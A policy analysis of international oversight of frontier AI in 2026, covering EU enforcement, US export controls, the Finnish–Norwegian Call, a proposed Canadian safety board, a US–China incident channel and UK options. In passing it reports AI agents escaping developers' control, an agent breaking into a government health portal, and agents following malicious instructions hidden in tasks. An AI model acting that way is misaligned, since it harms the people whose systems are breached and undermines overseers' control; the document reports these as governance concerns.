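Frontier AI meets the last condition only in part. A developer that trains one model for the whole world cannot test the European copy for dangerous capabilities and leave the American copy untested. But it can easily block users by country, or release a model in Europe a few months later than elsewhere. The EU is therefore likely to have more influence over how developers test and protect their models than over where they release them.

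The signatories of the EU's Code of Practice fit this expectation. Besides the American developers already named, Microsoft, IBM and Canada's Cohere signed in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no Chinese developer. So the Code covers most of the leading American companies, although their own government has no comparable law. It is unclear how much of their safety work is due to the Code, since many had made similar promises in Seoul a year earlier.

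The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November are better evidence, because no company had volunteered to answer them. According to Uuk, officials asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the summer's incidents. They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission could demand this information from two companies in San Francisco because both sell in Europe, but that does not show whether it can act on a bad answer.

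### What the home government can do

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide until the government rescinded the order. American officials had cut off customers in other countries without consulting anyone there. The AI Office could have removed the models only from the EU, and only after finding a legal ground under the AI Act.

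This is the best evidence that the home government has a power no foreign regulator can match, but it is weak evidence that the government will use that power for safety. An order restricting who may use a model does not make it safer for the people who still have access, and it need not affect work inside the company. In September the White House also asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, which made independent testing harder.

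The US government can put pressure on foreign regulators too. In a February 2025 memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties*, President Trump threatened tariffs against governments that burden American technology companies with discriminatory rules. The White House's summary named two EU laws, one on digital markets and one on online content. In a joint trade statement that August, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Days later, Trump threatened to impose new tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries that kept digital taxes or regulations.

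US threats have not made the EU give up its rules. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 in a case about online advertising. In December the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had promoted the EU's online content law, from entering the country. None of these disputes was mainly about the AI Act's duties for frontier models, which the Commission began enforcing on schedule.

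Fear of tariffs could make a bloc more hesitant to sanction developers that break its rules. Suppose a hypothetical developer makes a profit of €2,000 million in the bloc, would spend €100 million to comply and faces a fine of €600 million if it doesn't. A sanction would cost it both the fine and the profit, or €2,600 million in total, so it will comply if it puts the chance of a sanction above 100 ÷ 2,600, or about 3.8%. If fear of tariffs lowered that chance from 10% to 3%, the developer would expect to make more money by ignoring the rules, even though the law had not changed.

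Europe's market gives it less influence over Chinese developers. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

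### The Finnish–Norwegian initiative

Several governments have tried to bring the United States and China into a shared arrangement, or at least to build one that the two countries could join later. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Initiative | Participants | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call for Control of Frontier AI Models** | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Testing before release, shared incident reports, a possible UN institution | Open for endorsement; not binding |
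| **Paris declaration** | Finland, other governments, researchers and AI companies | Pledges to test for dangerous capabilities and share warnings | Announced on 9 November |
| **Technology Stability Board** | Proposed by Canada, which has held talks with the G7 | Evaluation of models before release | Not yet set up |
| **US–China dialogue** | The United States and China | Talks on risks and benefits; a channel for reporting incidents | First talks in September; workings of the channel not public |

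The Finnish–Norwegian plan for an international body to oversee AI, which newspapers reported in September, is the Call for Control. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it at the United Nations on 21 September. The proposed body is the last of its three demands.

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

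Twenty-two leaders signed the Call at its launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The Call sets no thresholds and creates no agency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it the same day and urged members to explore the institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

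Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But the IAEA has limited power over the five recognised nuclear powers, while an agency for frontier AI would have to begin with the countries leading in AI. The IAEA's compulsory inspections are mainly for countries that have given up nuclear weapons, and the five powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. The IAEA reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes.

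The Paris declaration differs in that companies joined it directly. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes pledges to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. A company can make such a promise without waiting for its government, but companies can easily miss voluntary deadlines, as happened with the Seoul commitments.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

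Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested in September that governments create an AI safety board modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 countries set up the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate national regulators and the bodies that write financial standards.

The Financial Stability Board's members, who include American and Chinese officials, agree on recommendations by consensus and review each other's progress, but the board cannot fine a bank or order a country to change its law. It also publishes an annual list of banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators then impose extra requirements on them. A technology board could publish a similar list of frontier models, so that governments at least agreed on which ones needed scrutiny.

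Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, wants the board to go further and evaluate models before release to check that they do what their developers intend, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The Financial Stability Board does not inspect individual banks, so it is a poor guide to how such a board would get access to a model. It also works through national regulators that already have legal powers over banks, whereas most members of a technology board would have no such powers over frontier developers.

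The FSB's current chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers in an August letter that many countries had no protocols for managing the development and release of advanced models, according to Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks*. He asked for steps to support safe release "on a global basis".

The civil-society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want the EU to back Canada's proposed global safety board. On 3 December, Canada's AI minister, Solomon, called the need for the board urgent but would not say whether governments had agreed to create it. He said "We're working with our allies", according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

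### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Meanwhile, China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two powers had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to the White House that week, both governments said they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

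ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. The United States refers to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and promises another exchange by November, while China uses "AI" and promises the exchange "in November".

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This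 would extend a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the Chinese account, Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue in November.

The incident channel would be the most useful result for other countries. But the two governments have not said publicly who will staff it or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

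In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to warn each other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach might not have led to a warning under Chan's test, but it would have under Triolo's if one of the targets had been Chinese.

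Triolo's first condition is an obstacle. The US federal government relies on companies to report voluntarily, and China's main reporting duty concerns illegal content. US officials can hardly warn Beijing about an accident that a company has not disclosed to them.

A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI would be most valuable in a similar crisis, when one government might mistake an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack.

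### American objections and China's position

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected international bodies' efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that good results depend on national independence, not bureaucratic management. Narcity reports that Trump repeated the message at the UN a year later, after calling the growing demands for regulation the product of a conspiracy.

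Trump has also said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. After the Shenzhen meeting he told reporters that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent thinks American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

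Bessent's argument has some merit. A better model can help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and an agreement that slowed only American companies would give China time to catch up. But a lead over China offers no protection when an American company's own agents escape, as they did in July. The administration has also agreed to discuss testing methods with China, so it evidently accepts some cooperation. It objects to an outside body supervising American companies. A request to exchange warnings probably has a better chance than a request for inspectors.

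China presents itself as a supporter of international rules. It wants the UN to lead, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. In Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination with the United States against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). None of these statements commits China to letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed new American rules of 16 November that restrict remote access to advanced chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists those rules among the strains on relations after the summit.

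The EU hopes that political change in the United States will improve the prospects for shared oversight. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The EU then renewed its push for a global agreement, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Von der Leyen sees the new Congress as a possible partner for talks on worldwide rules, but she does not expect quick results. Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, is raising the matter in the G7, the G20 and the UN.

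Congress cannot conclude an international agreement by itself. The president negotiates treaties, and two thirds of the Senate must approve them. Congress could pass a federal duty to report serious incidents, which would help any international channel, but Trump could veto the bill. The election somewhat raises the chance of American participation after January 2029, when Trump's term ends, but raises it much less for the next two years.

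### An agency backed by control of chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has designed a system that would give countries a material reason to take part. The system, set out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), begins with national law. Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run and later submit a risk assessment. Eventually they might need approval before starting a run, as they do for a rocket launch.

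Governments would also check that nobody was training a large model in secret. Auditors could receive anonymised reports on how much a data centre was using its chips, and might send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not reply in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the chip's work.

An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national systems and monitor whether countries kept to them. Like the IAEA, it would work to spread the benefits of the technology and prevent its misuse. It would grow out of the network of institutes, starting with joint evaluations and moving on to trial inspections of data centres.

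The incentive comes from a separate Secure Chips Agreement. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced AI chips, and a registry would track each chip by a unique number. This resembles the plan to certify states through trade in AI products, but customs officers could enforce it more easily because chips are physical objects they can identify. There are also very few chipmakers. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

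The plan assumes that developers will keep needing vast amounts of computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large data centres unnecessary.

American politics has been a bigger problem so far. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, an order by President Biden required developers to report large training runs. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The United States still controls chip exports, but mainly to keep its lead. Bessent said in November that the best chip China could buy with a licence was the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, and that China was ordering few of them while it built its own. If China succeeds, denying it foreign chips will no longer give it a reason to accept the agency's standards.

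Belfield's design gives the strongest incentive to join to countries that depend on imported chips, such as Canada or Kenya, which have no frontier developer to supervise. The United States has the weakest incentive, because it would have to run the system as well as submit to it. A coalition of other countries could not operate the system without American consent.

### What a coalition could do alone

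Suppose that the EU and the other countries whose leaders signed the Call decided to act together without either power.

Rule-making would be the easiest function to share. Participating governments could adopt the same duties for developers and accept the same documents, based on what the EU's AI Office already receives. A company that complies in the EU would then have little extra to do in Canada or Singapore. The rules would not bind a developer that sold nothing in any of the participating markets.

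To get **information**, the coalition could at first rely on the Commission's legal right to question companies, and the Commission could share the answers with members under confidentiality agreements. Members could write the same right into their own laws. But American export controls can also cover technical data, so the US government might stop a company from sending some details abroad.

Many Chinese models would be easier to test than American ones, because several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which any institute can download and examine without permission. The US institute CAISI did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025 and reported that agents built on them were far more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. CAISI had a national interest in that finding, but others could repeat the test. However,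 tests done after the weights are public come too late to prevent the release. For closed American models, the coalition could use the AI Office's right to examine those on the EU market, but would need the developer's consent to examine the rest.

A coalition may gain most from **incident handling**, because the victims are often in its own territory. According to VOA, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. In late November Canada disclosed an apparently AI-enabled attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. Both governments could examine their own computers without a developer's permission. If members shared technical details of such attacks within hours, others could fix the same weaknesses. They would still depend on the developer to correct the model, and they might never learn of an accident that stayed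 inside an American or Chinese laboratory.

**Enforcement** would be stronger than the EU's alone but would leave the largest gap. If every member withdrew a dangerous model at once, the developer would lose more profit than from a withdrawal in Europe alone, and any US retaliation would have to target 20 or more countries. But the members' own companies and hospitals would lose the model too. Smaller members might hold back for fear of losing access to other American models, as happened to everyone outside the United States in June.

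The coalition would also include the Netherlands, which could in principle stop ASML from exporting its chipmaking machines. But the machines contain American parts, so the United States could restrict them in return. An export ban would also not affect the chips developers already have. Members can inspect data centres in their own countries, but Trump has said he will not let American companies build data centres overseas, which would leave fewer to inspect. If a model became dangerous during training in California or Hangzhou, the coalition could warn its members and prepare their defences, but only the American or Chinese government could order the company to stop.

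## How the options apply to the United Kingdom

Britain would strengthen any such coalition. AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to figures in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain, unlike Norway, has a frontier developer on its territory. But Britain has no statute on frontier models, and AISI has access to new American models only as long as the companies and the White House allow it. The Labour government has also been repairing relations with the EU since 2024, and aligning more closely with it on AI could reduce goodwill towards Britain in Washington.

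### The summit of 20 November 2026

EU and UK leaders met in Brussels and announced that they had finished two negotiations that began after their first summit, in May 2025. One produced an agreement to create a common area for food, animals and plants. According to The Brussels Times, the agreement removes most certificates and controls on these goods when they move between Great Britain and the EU, and both sides expect it to apply from 1 March 2028.

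In return, Britain agreed in 2025 to follow EU food rules as they change ("timely dynamic alignment"), according to Edelman Global Advisory's *UK–EU Relations*. Under the same terms, an arbitration panel settles disputes, subject to the EU's Court of Justice. The EU promised to involve British officials early when it drafts new rules, but they get no vote.

The other agreement links the two carbon markets from 2028. Each side will recognise the other's emission allowances, so a power station in Yorkshire could cover its emissions with an allowance bought in Germany. Neither side will apply its carbon border charges to the other's goods. This is not quite mutual recognition, because Britain has also agreed to keep its carbon rules aligned with the EU's.

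The leaders agreed much less on AI, and their agreement doesn't require either side to do anything about frontier models. They plan to launch a Digital Partnership early in 2027. It covers areas that "could" include AI security and safety, according to the paragraph quoted in *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*, an analysis by the technology trade association techUK. Elsewhere in the statement, the two sides speak of "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", according to ITPro's *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*.

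| Field | Method | What Britain gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Food, animals and plants** | Dynamic alignment with EU rules | Far fewer border checks |
| **Carbon** | Mutual recognition of allowances, with aligned rules | Exemption from the EU's border charge |
| **Selected supply chains** | British measures that produce results consistent with the EU's | Joint protection against disruption and circumvention |
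| **AI safety** | Possible cooperation under the Digital Partnership | Nothing definite yet |

The same two partners chose a different method for each field largely because the benefits differ. The EU checks British food at the border and will drop the checks only if British food rules match its own, so Britain had something specific to gain by aligning. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the Treasury expected the summit's agreements to add up to 0.5% to GDP, according to Sözcü's *Brexit sonrası İngiltere ile arasında 3 kritik anlaşma*. Language models face no such border check. A British or American company can already sell one in the EU by complying with the AI Act, so aligning British rules with the Act would remove hardly any barriers.

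Carbon allowances also have a common unit, one tonne of carbon dioxide, so two systems can exchange them once both count emissions in the same way. Safety evaluations have no such unit, and one institute's "safe" may mean something different from another's.

The supply-chain paragraph may be the most useful precedent for AI. Where the two sides agree to protect a particular supply chain, Britain "would ensure outcomes consistent with the relevant EU measures". techUK notes that the list includes emerging technologies. Britain could choose its own legal means of doing this, but the EU doesn't undertake to match British measures in return.

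Even the finished agreements will take effect only if the two sides also agree to cut the fees EU students pay at British universities, according to a report by the news agency DPA cited by the Greek news site ot.gr. The two sides aim to settle that within six months. An agreement on AI safety could also get caught in an unrelated dispute, as Swiss medical devices did.

### Who wants alignment with the AI Act

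Technology ministers resisted alignment with EU AI rules for months while Keir Starmer was prime minister, according to City AM's *Starmer’s Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation*, published in May 2026. Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, said Britain's "pragmatic, not dogmatic" approach gave it an edge over Brussels. An unnamed official feared that Britain would lose its "freedom to flex" between the EU and the United States. Richard Windsor, an analyst at Radio Free Mobile, called the EU's approach "a disaster" because it tries to regulate technologies that do not yet exist.

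The fear of losing investment is more convincing as an objection to the whole AI Act than to its rules on frontier models alone. Those rules would bind very few British companies, and most of the American developers that Britain hopes to attract have already signed the EU's Code of Practice. The fear of American retaliation is harder to dismiss, especially after the White House cut off AISI's access to new models in September.

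Zach Meyers proposed a middle course in *In the UK's plans for AI, Brussels still looms large*, published by the Centre for European Reform in 2024, soon after Labour took office. He recommends that Britain give developers of the most powerful models duties compatible with the EU's, but leave the uses of AI, such as hiring, to existing British law. He argues that developers will probably follow the EU's model rules worldwide, so similar British rules would do little extra damage to innovation.

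Meyers concedes that, by the same argument, Britain may not need its own rules at all. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 suggests that it might need them, because a developer can comply with EU law everywhere without showing AISI anything.

He wanted the UK to set a higher and clearer threshold than the EU's, and to treat companies that meet EU standards as complying with British law. He also wanted developers to do the testing and AISI to supervise, partly because few officials have AI skills. Later events have weakened the case for this second proposal. AISI's testers found weaknesses in GPT-5 that OpenAI then fixed, and the incidents of summer 2026 showed that developers do not always know what their agents are doing.

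Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to go much further than Meyers. In September it called the existing law "patchy and confused", Mondaq reports, and asked for a new law covering AI throughout its life and supply chain. The committee also wants an independent oversight body and a statutory basis for AISI. OpenAI has also asked for AI-specific rules, with a central role for AISI, to replace the present approach, in which each industry's regulator deals with AI in its own field. That would probably suit OpenAI, which already works with AISI and would otherwise face many regulators. But OpenAI could no longer refuse AISI access if the law let AISI demand it.

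Voters seem to favour stronger powers. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 88% of people in Britain wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a serious risk, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*.

### The bill that has not arrived

In July 2024 the government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. It first planned a narrow bill that would have required companies to submit their models to AISI for testing. Mediafax reported in June 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

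Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* criticises the government for having published neither a bill nor a consultation by March 2026. Burnham became prime minister in July, and there was still no progress in September, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

The only bill specifically about the most powerful AI comes from Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* describes the bill's aim as a ban on artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can displace, evade or disable the human authorities responsible. It would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build such a system.

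A definition based on what a system could do to the state is hard to apply before the system exists, so the bill would rely mainly on the controls on precursors. MPs were due to debate the bill on 13 November. Without government support, it is very unlikely to become law.

Burnham took a stronger position on 30 November, after AISI had briefed him and a cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, telling a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. But the measures in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* are a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a push for international agreement. Neither gives AISI the power to require anything of developers.

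### Which EU rules reach Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland follows EU rules on goods under the Windsor Framework, the 2023 agreement that revised its post-Brexit arrangements. The AI Act's duties for frontier models do not apply there, and current plans would not extend them to models that people use online.

The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes two routes by which an EU law can reach Northern Ireland. Under one, a law that amends another already on the Windsor Framework's list applies automatically unless the UK government vetoes it using the Stormont Brake. The government can do this only if at least 30 Assembly members from two or more parties request it, and the change is significant and likely to have a lasting effect on everyday life.

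A wholly new law applies only if a joint EU-UK committee adds it to the list. The UK government normally needs a cross-community vote in the Assembly before it agrees. It can agree without the vote if the law would create no new regulatory border between Northern Ireland and Great Britain.

The AI Act has taken both routes. Six of its articles amend older product laws, such as those on motor vehicles, and already apply. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/800* (2025) contains a draft covering the rest, which would add the Act only as far as it sets conditions for putting products on the market or into service. According to the UK government's *Joint statement following the meeting of the Specialised Committee* (2026), officials from both sides finished discussing the consequences in May 2026 and sent the matter to the joint committee.

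In early November the UK government confirmed that the Act's rules would cover only physical goods with AI built in, such as a smart speaker with a voice assistant. UA.News' *Northern Ireland to apply separate EU AI rules* reports that Hamish Falconer, the minister responsible, said this would create no new regulatory border. The absence of a new border is the legal condition that lets the UK government agree without the Assembly's consent. It is unclear whether the joint committee has formally adopted the decision.

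A developer therefore does not take on duties under the Act merely because people in Belfast use its chatbot. The draft does not mention general-purpose models, so there is some doubt about whether the maker of the model inside the smart speaker has duties. In practice that maker will usually have the full duties anyway, because the same speaker is on sale in Dublin.

More AI rules are coming through the amendment route. In July 2026 the EU changed its machinery law so that the Commission can add AI safety requirements for certain machines by August 2028. An Assembly committee opened a public survey on the change, received no responses, and concluded that neither condition for the brake was met. The Cabinet Office (2026) had told the committee that manufacturers who ignored the new requirements would probably struggle to get the CE mark, which machinery needs for sale in Northern Ireland.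 Even a successful veto might therefore have changed little for manufacturers.

### If Britain adopted the AI Act's model rules

Suppose Parliament copied the Act's rules on general-purpose models and promised to follow later changes, as Britain has done for food.

An American developer would notice little at first, because it could send the UK the documents it already prepares for the EU's AI Office. But a second authority could then fine it or withdraw its model from the market. If both authorities withdrew the model, the developer would lose a market of about 520 million people, rather than the 450 million in the EU alone.

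A start-up in Leeds that builds legal software on an American model would have no new duties and would gain a right to technical information from the model's developer. If it trained its own small general-purpose model, it would need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, even if it sold only in Britain. These requirements would reopen the government's dispute with musicians such as Elton John and Kate Bush over the use of their work to train AI.

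These rules would need enforcing, and AISI has the most relevant staff. Legal powers would end its dependence on developers' consent, but engineers who now discuss weaknesses freely with AISI might want to speak to a lawyer first.

Britain would gain enforceable rights to information and the power to take a dangerous model off its market. But the EU's rules apply mainly to models on the market, while AISI's most valuable work happens before release. If the White House responded by telling developers to withhold new models from AISI again, Britain might lose early access in exchange for rights over models already in use. That would be a poor trade if AISI could no longer warn ministers before a launch.

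Britain would also give up control over later changes if it adopted the EU's rules by treaty. If it copied them without one, Parliament could reject any EU amendment it disliked, and developers would still save most of the cost of complying with two different laws. A treaty is worth the loss of control only if the EU offers something in return, such as the AI Office's test results and incident reports.

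### If AISI and the AI Office recognised each other's work

This option leaves each side's laws unchanged and would fit well within the Digital Partnership. Neither AISI nor the AI Office certifies frontier models, so an agreement would have to be about evidence. The AI Office could promise to consider every serious AISI finding when it decides which models to evaluate. It could also ask to appoint AISI's staff as outside experts, although it would have to consider AISI's agreements with the developer when judging the staff's independence. In return, the AI Office could give AISI confidential information that it obtains by law.

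For an American developer, one test might replace two, though it would probably ask for limits on what AISI may pass on to Brussels.

The Leeds start-up would see no difference, because it would still have to follow the AI Act for its EU customers. But a small British model-testing company could benefit if the agreement also covered independent evaluators.

AISI would get a source of information that does not depend on its own agreements with developers. But it would have to write some reports to a standard that could survive a challenge in an EU court, which would take time away from testing.

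Under this option, Britain would keep its freedom to legislate and the cost would be low, but AISI could again lose access to the models it promises to test. A legal right to test them would make the promise more credible, so the human rights committee's proposal for a statutory AISI matters even to people who want no alignment with the EU.

### If the two sides agree nothing on AI

An American developer would continue to follow the AI Act in the EU and cooperate voluntarily in Britain. The Leeds start-up would follow EU rules only for sales to the EU. Those sales might become harder, though, because the EU is considering a Cloud and AI Development Act that would favour European suppliers in public contracts. techUK, a trade association, estimates that British companies could miss out on about £20 billion of contracts, according to ITPro, but legislators are still negotiating the law. An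 agreement on frontier safety would not by itself prevent that loss.

AISI would keep working under its arrangements with developers and with partners such as Canada, Norway and the United States, but none of these arrangements guarantees it access to a model for testing.

Britain would be free to write a different law. It could cover foreign developers whose systems might foreseeably harm people in Britain, as experts suggested in 2024, or regulate training, which would reach Google DeepMind's work in London. But the government already has this freedom and has not used it since promising a bill in July 2024.

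Burnham said that AI tools had enabled the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, though investigators have not established who was responsible. Even if a frontier model helped the attackers, no British rule specific to such models currently requires its developer to report that. EU rules might not lead to a report either, because the victim was outside the EU.

Without an agreement with Brussels, Britain's main hope for shared rules is the G20, the group of large economies that it chairs in 2027. Burnham wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on 27–28 November that year. It would be a common minimum with four parts, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* sets out:

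- people can notice when an AI system goes wrong and intervene;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents;
- independent experts check how well developers manage those risks;
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine.

The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so the Compact could reach the countries that matter most. But the group decides by consensus and cannot enforce what its leaders sign. President Trump, who says the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, will still be in office when they meet.

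He may find independent checks easier to accept than it seems, because six American companies have already agreed to an external auditor under the White House Accord. It would be harder to persuade him that the auditor should also report to governments in London, Brussels or Beijing.
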